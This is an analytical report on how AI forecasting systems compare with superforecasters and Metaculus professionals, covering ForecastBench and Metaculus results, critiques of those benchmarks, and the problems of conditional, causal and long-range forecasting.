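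One reader of the October 2025 results from Bastani and colleagues objected that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. The leading AI entries have since moved closer to a crowd by combining several forecasts, though eight runs of one model probably share more mistakes than eight people do.

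### From a clear lead to statistical parity

In the first results, Karger and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The superforecasters led Claude by 0.020 on dataset questions and by 0.033 on market questions, and their overall lead was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Claude's prompt included market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136. Adding recent news articles to the prompts did not help.

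| Date | Superforecasters' Brier score | Best AI entry's Brier score | Superforecasters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results, 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
| January 2026 | about 0.085 | 0.102 (Grok 4.20 preview, tied with Cassi) | 0.017 |
| 6 July 2026 | about 0.094 | between 0.094 and 0.104 | at most about 0.010 |

The 2024 figures are plain Brier scores, while the later ones include a difficulty adjustment that changes as questions resolve, so the superforecasters' lead is a better measure of progress than either side's score. The July row converts Brier Index scores from Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), which reports 69.3 for the superforecasters in first place and 67.7 for the company's Foresight-v3 in fourth. The best AI system scored between the two.

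In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues split the ranking into two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard measures models as their developers supply them, with a standard prompt and no tools or market prices. The tournament leaderboard includes market prices in the prompt and allows any method, such as web search, extra training and combinations of models. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

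The October results show why ForecastBench needed separate tournament and baseline leaderboards. GPT-4.5 was the best model on the tournament leaderboard partly because it copied the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying hides progress because it lets an old model score nearly as well as a new one. The best tournament scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 a year, compared with 0.036 on the baseline leaderboard, where models had no prices to copy. By then, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd.

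Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January 2026 two outside entries, from xAI and Cassi, had overtaken all of the institute's own runs. They extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to match the superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026, on market questions in August and overall in November, with a 95% interval for the overall date of January 2026 to November 2027. AI matched the superforecasters a little earlier than expected on both question types, in May on dataset questions and at the end of June on market questions.

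People had expected slower progress. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. As of 6 July, no AI system had beaten the human score overall, which is a stricter standard than matching it.

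On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though this does not prove that they were equally accurate.

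The institute also reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions, up from one shortly before. Three entries from another developer, Torchcast, held the top places.

On market questions, Cassi became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters, and an anonymous entry also did so. The institute considered this more significant than the dataset results because market questions often require judgment about unusual events. Dominus gives 29 June as the date when an AI system first outranked the superforecasters. The name of Cassi's entry includes the date 10 May, and 29 June is 50 days later, which is the soonest ForecastBench lists a new entry. Cassi therefore seems to have been above the superforecasters already when it joined the ranking.

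In April, Good Judgment reported market scores of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI entry on the Brier Index, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. Submitting the market prices from the due date would have scored 76.3, slightly better than the best AI entry. This had changed a lot by August, when Cassi's new entry beat the market by 0.022 in Brier score.

Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was much less secure. According to Dominus, the 95% interval for Cassi's advantage over the market was 0.006 to 0.040, and the interval for the superforecasters' advantage was 0.002 to 0.035. The two averages differed by only 0.005. The intervals are similarly wide, which suggests that Cassi's score, like the superforecasters', depended on a fairly small number of settled questions.

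### How the leading systems work

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It retrieves pages through the search company Tavily and discards old or irrelevant ones. Several models then forecast the question, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. In the version Bastani and colleagues described in January, the forecasting models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Cassi does not statistically correct its forecasts for calibration, because it found that current models are already broadly well calibrated.

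For market questions, if the forecast differs greatly from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Cassi's entry with this step scored nearly 0.01 better than its entry without it, a difference of more than half the superforecasters' lead at the time. By July the company had also improved how the system gathers and organizes information and had connected it to more data sources.

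xAI used a much simpler method. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question, web search, a search of posts on X and a tool for running Python code, then averaged eight forecasts. The tie between the two entries in January suggests that an elaborate scaffold is not necessary for a good score, though the entries used different models, so the comparison can't show how much Cassi's scaffold contributed. Lightning Rod's Foresight-v3 reached fourth place in July with a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

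### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied to the July announcement eight days later. It sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to dispute that a machine can replace them. The AI developers have the opposite interest, and they supply most of the evidence about how their systems work.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that the human baseline is fixed, while AI developers can submit a better system every two weeks. The institute agrees that the extrapolation from 2024 is getting weaker. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that superforecasters may also have become more accurate since 2024, for example by using AI.

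Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 round did not show superforecasters at their best. It describes them as working "largely alone" and cites a randomized trial from the Good Judgment Project in which teams did better than individuals. That description omits the group stage, when participants could discuss every question, although a few days of discussion among people new to a task is different from work by an established team. Good Judgment says that at least 16 superforecasters work on each question in a basic client job, with a red team challenging their reasoning, and that they update their forecasts as news arrives.

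AI entries also submit only one forecast per question in each round, so the lack of updating limits both sides and does not make the test unfair to people. But it makes the result a poor guide to how AI compares with the service Good Judgment sells.

Good Judgment also complains that the questions favor looking things up. In the September 2025 round, dataset questions asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later and whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. The company says nobody hires superforecasters for questions like these. Developers also know the question templates now, while the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. Karger and colleagues publish past questions and outcomes for developers to use in training. Training on these templates may improve a system's performance on ForecastBench but not its forecasting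 elsewhere.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, which is one reason it emphasized Cassi's result on market questions. But Good Judgment points out that the institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases are very useful for answering these questions. Looking up data is still part of forecasting, so the objection applies mainly to claims that the market score measures judgment about new and unusual situations.

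Copying market prices is a more plausible explanation for some results than for others. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement included neither GPT-4.5's near-perfect correlation with market prices nor any analysis of whether the newer systems do something similar. Cassi's system does use those prices, but it outperformed the market. Copying alone could at best have matched the market, so it can't explain Cassi's position, although luck might.

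Good Judgment cites the US interest-rate cut of September 2025 as evidence that superforecasters add information beyond the market price. Its forecasters held at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system in the Financial Times comparison was at times below 90%. They were right, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.006 worse than theirs, and the company chose this single event as its example.

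Participants in the institute's February survey raised the objection about repeated entries. One respondent, quoted by Good Judgment, wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Because of the winner's curse, this is a serious concern when a single entry is slightly ahead of the superforecasters, as Cassi was on market questions.

Luck is a less convincing explanation when 17 entries on the preliminary leaderboard rank above the superforecasters, but the results are not independent. Three of the entries came from Torchcast, and entries in the same round answer the same questions. All 17 are also compared with the same human score, so if the superforecasters were unlucky in July 2024, or if the difficulty adjustment slightly underrates them, every AI entry looks better by comparison.

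Good Judgment says it has not found language models to match superforecasters in its own client work, but it describes the sample as small and gives no scores. It also noted in July that Metaculus' professionals had led the bots by a large margin. The two seasons Metaculus has reported since, most recently in Wilson's December results, no longer support that statement.

### The leaderboard and the planned rematch

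The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned in its announcement that rankings may change as more questions settle, and that the intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute also rejects the idea that AI has exhausted the benchmark, since the superforecasters' median is a reference point and a system could still do much better.

On 10 August, the latest date for which Dominus gives market scores, Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters 75.6. Market and dataset questions have equal weight in the overall score, so each of the superforecasters' 57 settled market questions counts about nine times as much as each of their 521 dataset outcomes. Another 33 of their market questions were still open after two years, so their score is weak evidence of how well they forecast the longer-range questions that Good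 Judgment considers most important.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he judged that they were close, citing the July announcement among other evidence. He works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting systems.

The institute planned three changes for autumn 2026: a new round with superforecasters, updated dataset questions, and quantile questions. In a quantile question, forecasters give a value instead of a probability, such as the weekly change in Apple's share price that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. These questions would partly address Good Judgment's complaint that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. By early December, the institute appears not to have published results from the new superforecaster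 round or the quantile questions. On 19 November Alexander, who had recently spoken with people at the institute, still relied on the July announcement for his ForecastBench evidence.

A new round would allow a direct comparison of AI systems and superforecasters on the same questions, without relying on a chain of older models to link them. Short-term dataset questions could give a first result within weeks, but market questions would take longer.

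Good Judgment expects that another one-time round would "merely reset the clock", because the human scores would immediately start to become outdated again. It proposes a permanent public contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions nominated by governments and companies. This would keep the human baseline current, but the organizers would have to keep paying for experts' time, which Karger and colleagues found too expensive to use on paired questions in 2024.

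## AI systems against professional forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus has more current human scores than ForecastBench because in most seasons it pays ten of its Pro Forecasters to answer some of the same questions as the bots at nearly the same time.

### How Metaculus matches the teams

Each week in Spring 2026, Metaculus gave the Pros a random sample of the upcoming bot questions, adjusted slightly to space out their work. Over 14 weeks, that came to 100 questions. Of the 99 that counted, 63 were yes-or-no, 27 numeric and nine multiple choice. The Pros had three days for each question and worked in a private tournament, where they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of those three days. Neither group could see the other's forecasts.

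Metaculus then combines each side's answers into a team forecast. It takes the median for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and averages the curves for numeric ones. The Pro team includes all ten Pros. The ten bots on the other team qualify by their total score on the other two thirds of the questions, much as the Pros qualified by their earlier record on the platform.

This keeps luck on the shared questions from affecting which bots are selected, and it changed who was on the team. Four of the ten bots on the spring team were not among the ten best bots on the shared questions. Cassi's bot was among the ten best but was not on the team.

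### From a clear lead to no detectable gap

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score per question. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
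| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

When the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%. The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. Metaculus published no comparison with Pros for Fall 2025.

In the first four seasons, the bots did not seem to gain on the Pros, although their makers kept switching to better models. All four intervals include −15, so, as Metaculus points out, the true gap could have been about that size throughout. The intervals for Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 do not overlap, so the gap almost certainly narrowed between those seasons.

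The change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The summer gap is smaller, but the estimate is less precise and is consistent with a lead of 6 points for either side. Averaging the two 2026 results, weighted by precision, gives about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This interval rules out a Pro lead as large as those in 2025, but not a small one.

The gap could also have shrunk because the questions changed. If Pros and bots give nearly the same answer to most questions, neither can outscore the other by much, and their scores differed much less from question to question in the spring than in Q2 2025. As a rough check, Metaculus' own bot based on OpenAI's o3 placed second of 96 in Q2 2025, but an o3 bot with almost the same prompt finished outside the top 20 of 173 in Spring 2026. The leading bots had clearly overtaken it, although o3's background knowledge was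 also going out of date.

The bots improved on every type of question after Q2 2025. By spring, their score had risen from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −23.2 to +3.5 on numeric questions and from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against relying on this breakdown because the numbers of questions are small.

### Which side the design favors

The Pros have the advantage of more time and can read each other's comments. A Pro who has misread the settlement rules can learn this from a colleague, whereas a bot has to catch the mistake itself.

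Pros may also use AI. Metaculus (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, raised forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. A near-tie with people who may have had such help is stronger evidence of the bots' skill than a near-tie with unaided people would be. It is hard to tell how much stronger, because Metaculus' spring analysis gives no figures on the Pros' use of AI.

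The bots have later news than the Pros. Pros can revise a forecast until the question closes, but some questions close at four in the morning, and a Pro who answered the previous afternoon will miss anything that happened overnight. This matters most for questions that resolve within days, because one more night of news seldom changes much on a question with two months to run. Bot makers could also switch models or fix errors during the season.

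The bots' lead on numeric questions may partly reflect how each side enters its forecasts. Metaculus has removed the advantage that spiky curves gave on whole-number questions, but a program can still specify an unusual distribution more precisely than a person entering it by hand on a screen.

Nobody has measured these advantages. When the teams are about one point apart, any of them could determine which team finishes ahead.

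### Single forecasters and larger teams

The Pros look stronger when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot on the shared questions, and two bots finished above the tenth. But in the summer, according to Wilson, the top bot came fifth, behind four Pros, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

Some of the spring result comes from ranking by total score, which puts a bot at a disadvantage for every question it doesn't answer. Preseen-Chestnut placed 15th overall after answering only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average of 23.2 was the fifth highest in the top 20, behind four Pros. But the interval around that average runs from 11.2 to 35.1, so the bot may have been lucky in the questions it answered. The best Pro averaged 25.3 and the top-ranked bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5, with overlapping intervals.

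The ten Pros averaged 22.6 points each. Six of the ten bots on the team averaged 18.0, and the other four placed below 20th. Yet the two teams finished only 1.25 points apart, so combining forecasts appears to have helped the bots more than the Pros. This would make sense if the Pros had already taken one another's arguments into account before submitting, because their individual forecasts would then include some of the benefit of teamwork, and taking the median would improve them less.

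Combining bots helps only up to a point. Against the Pros in the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond that, then leveled off at about 50 bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, about as far behind the Pros as the ten best bots had been in 2024.

A simple model explains most of this. If n equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts leaves

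r + (1 − r)/n

of the original squared error. Bots that use the same few models and read the same news make many of the same mistakes, so r is probably high. With r at 0.6, two bots leave 80% of the error, ten leave 64% and 173 leave 60%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first ten, and beyond that even a slight drop in the quality of new members outweighs what remains.

The drop on Metaculus is more than slight because bots join the team in order of rank, so each new member ranks below the last. More than a third of the spring field were Metaculus' own bots, which share one prompt, and only one of them reached the top 20. A few bad forecasts have little effect on a median, but weak bots can distort it once they are in the majority. On numeric questions, the teams average their members' probability curves, so each bot that puts its probability in the wrong place lowers the team's curve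 at the right answer.

### What separates good bots from weak ones

In the first year of the tournaments, the choice of language model mattered more than anything built around it. A simple bot that Metaculus based on OpenAI's o1 came first in Q1 2025. Wilson and Bash report that the best outside entry that quarter came from Mantic, which had five people working on its bot. Most other participants had avoided o1 because of its cost.

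Bots also do better when the model reasons for longer. In the spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored higher with more effort. If effort made no difference, that result would have a 1 in 256 chance, although the eight comparisons are not fully independent because they used the same questions. Among the three pairs with scores near the top of the table, GPT-5.1 gained the most, rising from 4.6 to 11.3 points, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 6.2 to 8.9 and GPT-5.2 from 6.5 to 8.6. This is the cleanest evidence in the spring data because only one setting differed within each pair.

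The search comparison was much less informative. Of the eleven bots that used DeepSeek-R1, the one that searched with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 points and the one that used AskNews averaged 3.2. Another did no research, yet its interval overlapped with that of the AskNews bot. Models in ForecastGym were far more accurate with search results than without them, so the overlap more likely reflects how little one season can detect than a lack of benefit from research.

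The scaffold has become more important as bot makers have converged on the same models. By Fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey used a leading model. That season the top five bots beat a simple bot with a comparable model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that new models add about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding would be worth roughly six to twelve months of model progress. Alexander similarly puts ordinary chatbots about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

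The nine-month estimate is probably somewhat high. Metaculus picked the five bots because they had finished at the top of a field of 134, so their lead includes some luck. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots dropped from second in Q2 2025 to 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 in the spring. Metaculus takes this as a sign of continuing improvement, but the last two ranks are both just outside the top tenth, so the bot's relative position changed a lot before the fall and hardly at all after it.

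Elaborate designs also create more opportunities for errors. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring, traced an 80-point loss on one question to a units error. The bot lost about 150 more points by missing ten questions. Tuning a prompt to the wrong target can also make forecasts worse. Metaculus adjusted a prompt for GPT-4.1 until its forecasts agreed better with the human crowd's, but in live use that fall the adjusted prompt averaged 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary prompt.

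Metaculus also surveys bot makers about their methods and compares the answers with their bots' scores. In *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, grace_mclain (2026) presented the fall results as a guide to what winners did differently. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* repeats the analysis for 42 bots from the spring and finds that the practices that looked most promising in the fall were mostly no longer associated with success.

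| Practice | Correlation with score, Fall 2025 | Correlation with score, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping extreme forecasts | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Some of the fall survey's figures cover only prize winners, while the spring survey's figures cover bots with at least 100 scored questions. Still, if a practice strongly improved forecasts, its effect should have appeared in both surveys.

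In the spring, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation, at 0.42. Its p-value was 0.007, but correcting for the 33 features tested raised that to 0.238, well above Metaculus's threshold of 0.05. Makers who switched to the newest model may also have taken more care with their bots in other ways. A controlled comparison, like the one for reasoning effort, avoids that problem.

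### The open Cups

Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions on topics such as elections in Nepal or an American attack on Iran.

| Cup | Leading outside bot | Metaculus' own bot, among all entrants | Metaculus' own bot, among regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | – | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
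| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |
| Summer 2026, on 20 August | laertes, 1st | – | – |

In the spring, Metaculus' own bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of regular participants, those who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Most people who enter a Cup answer only a few questions and cannot build up a large total, so beating 97% or 99% of human entrants is much less impressive than it sounds.

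The outside bots' results do not have this weakness, since third or fourth place is high in either group. People took the top two places in Spring 2026, ahead of Preseen. Alexander notes that luck plays a large part in every such contest and calls the result a statistical dead heat. But a Cup has only fifty questions, too few to distinguish a dead heat from a moderate lead for either side.

de Neufville, who works with Preseen, gives examples of how its bot competes. For one Cup question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDF files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A person could do the same, but he estimates that a model can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take him a week. He also reports that bots cannot read some web pages that people can, and sometimes miss connections between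 events.

On 20 August, while the Summer 2026 Cup was still under way, bots held five of the top ten places. The bot laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, and bots from Cassi and Mantic had 557 and 533. The standings were provisional, and a single surprising outcome could have reordered them. On 16 September, The Economist reported that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. Alexander cites this article to support his claim that AI equals or beats top people in the Cup.

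A bot that places well on several separate sets of questions is less likely to have done so by luck. Mantic's bot placed fourth in the Fall 2025 Cup, fourth in the Spring 2026 bot tournament and fifth in the August standings. But on the 99 questions that both it and the Pros answered that spring, it averaged 12.9 points and finished behind all ten Pros.

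## Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask whether something will happen within a few weeks or months. People making decisions usually need to know what will happen if they act, and the effects may take years to appear. A government considering a vaccine mandate, for example, wants to know how many deaths it would prevent compared with leaving vaccination voluntary.

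### Conditional answers and causal effects

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another occurs. Alexander imagines someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The correct answer may be yes even if a Democratic victory would not harm the economy, because a bad economy in 2026 would help the opposition win and might well last into 2027.

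A correct conditional forecast can be mistaken for a claim about cause and effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is weak on election day in 2026. If it is weak, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning, and there is a 70% chance of a bad economy in 2027. If it is strong, the Democrats have a 40% chance of winning, and the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 20%. Suppose also that the election result has no effect on the economy. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is then 49% if the Democrats win and 29% if they lose. Both figures are correct answers to the conditional question, but a voter would be wrong to blame the 20-point difference on the Democrats, because it arises only from a weak economy making both their victory and a bad 2027 more likely.

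To estimate the causal effect, the forecaster has to compare victory and defeat in the same economy, then average over the possible economies:

chance of a bad 2027 under a Democratic victory = 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

The calculation for a defeat is identical, so the effect is zero. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute similarly described causal forecasts to Alexander as combinations of conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people about but manageable for AI. At least one company is trying something similar, though Alexander says nobody has studied how well it works. The method will fail if the forecaster leaves out a factor that affects both the election and the economy. It will also fail if she holds constant something that the election changes, such as the next budget, because that hides part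 of the effect.

Companies already sell both conditional and causal forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to one function for events outside their control and another for their own choices, such as how much to spend on a project. Customers can therefore ask causal questions directly, but they usually can't check the answers.

### Conditions that never come true

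If the Democrats lose, nobody can score a forecast of what would have followed their victory. Prediction markets refund bets in such cases. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, organizers need about 500 conditional questions to get 100 they can score.

Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on questions with unlikely conditions, because these are scored only if the condition is met. Being wrong by 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score on a question that is certain to be scored, but only 0.002 if the condition has a 5% chance of being met.

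Even when the condition is met, organizers can score only one of the two forecasts being compared. After a Democratic victory they find out what the economy did, but not what it would have done after a defeat. Similarly, forecasts on the paired questions in Karger and colleagues' original ForecastBench imply a conditional forecast (the chance of both events divided by the chance of the first), but organizers can test it only if the first event happens.

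Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. This account comes from Alexander, who gives no scores, model names or number of questions. The researchers he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected a better measurement within a few months.

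### Replaying a strategy game

A simulated world avoids the problem of unmet conditions, because researchers can run it again with one change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a test based on Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on the Civilization series. FOCUS, an earlier IARPA program on counterfactual forecasting, used games of Civilization V for the same reason.

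Forecasters receive a report on the game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and six maps. Ordinary questions ask about the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For causal questions, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the computer play on. In one pilot they changed a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the outcome with and without being told of the change, and the researchers scored both forecasts against the altered game.

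All nine models did better when they knew about the change, with average gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is an easy test, because some of the benchmark's questions are about the size of a treasury, and it takes little causal insight to see that adding 500 gold will increase it.

A control test with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the change to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition, not just to the word "if". But its forecasts with the change to a republic scored much worse than always answering 50% would have.

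The pilots also compare outcomes from single runs, where chance can affect the result as much as the change does. Lee and colleagues propose replaying each starting position many times with different random numbers to measure how often it leads to a given outcome.

On the ordinary questions, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The models answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly, so misreading the reports doesn't explain the decline. They also underestimated the risk of disaster. Each model named a level that it thought the treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, but at the two longest horizons the treasury fell below that level about half the time.

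Alexander suggests that although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions may be similar in both. Nobody has tested this. On ordinary questions, the Freeciv scores of 30 models had a correlation of 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation with a general index of AI capability was similar, at 0.48, so the agreement may only reflect general ability. There is also no useful human standard. In a pilot with ten people and 24 questions, the average human forecast was no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

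Freeciv has fixed rules and its computer players follow scripts, so success there would not show that a model can predict how voters or companies will react to a new policy. Failure would be more informative, because a model that confuses correlation with causation in a simple, well-documented world will probably make the same mistake in a complicated one. Researchers can also score some real-world causal forecasts by collecting them before the results of a randomized trial come out, but few large political decisions can be randomized.

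### Decades ahead

Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave an estimate of 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody will know until 2040.

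Good Judgment points out that the questions settled so far on ForecastBench are mostly those with the shortest horizons. There is also little evidence on how well people forecast over long horizons. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues analyzed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about two slow-changing subjects, the spread of nuclear weapons and the borders of states, over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders as the horizon lengthened. How far ahead people can forecast therefore depends partly on the subject, and a good score on one long-range topic is weak evidence about another.

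Forecasts of catastrophes are even harder to check because catastrophes are rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. In September the median was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and human experts on the institute's panel gave 2%. There is only one history to check these forecasts against, and telling a 2% risk from a 6% risk would take about 140 independent histories by the usual statistical standards.

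Some of the dashboard's forecasts are conditional. Each model's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the condition that AI capabilities reach the 75th percentile of its own six-month forecast. A world with faster progress might also have more investment or weaker regulation, so slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by the same factor.

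*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks. At the higher rate, such an epidemic would occur about once every 67 years on average.

Researchers can look for earlier events that would change a long-range forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build networks of questions about such events for AI risk. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing in the next year. If the sign would raise the chance of disaster to 25%, its absence would lower it to about 6%. Organizers can score the forecast of the warning sign within a year, but they still can't check whether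 25% was the right figure for the disaster.

### Scoring without an outcome

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) checks the consistency of the probabilities that models give for a company's share returns several years ahead, on the assumption that the company is still listed. Forecasts can pass these checks and still be inaccurate.

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues proposed in 2021, gives forecasters a reason to make an effort when nobody can establish the truth. The organizers divide skilled forecasters into groups that cannot communicate, and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If forecasters expect the other group to try to find the truth, the best way to predict its median is to try to find the truth themselves.

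Reciprocal scoring works less well when forecasters share a mistaken belief. If the other group's median is 5%, a forecaster who privately believes 30% should report something close to 5% to score well. The squared-error penalty would be 0.0625 for reporting 30% and zero for reporting 5%. If the event then happens, the Brier scores against the actual outcome are 0.49 for 30% and 0.90 for 5%, so reciprocal scoring has rewarded the worse forecast. The danger is greater with AI systems, since copies of one model would produce matching forecasts almost automatically.

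Asking people to predict other people's answers also makes the results easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, after readers found an error involving such a question.

### The record on AI progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly forecasts about AI from 339 experts. Events have since made some of these forecasts out of date, so AI progress is a useful test of how forecasters handle a fast-changing subject.

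In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes his own misses:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
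| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both test scores. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His comparison does not use a common set of questions, and superforecasters were not always the most cautious group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

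Todd blames his misses partly on the speed-up in AI progress in 2024, when he placed his forecasts about halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress later takes it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected closer to 12%.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. In September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, was produced with AI and followed in November.

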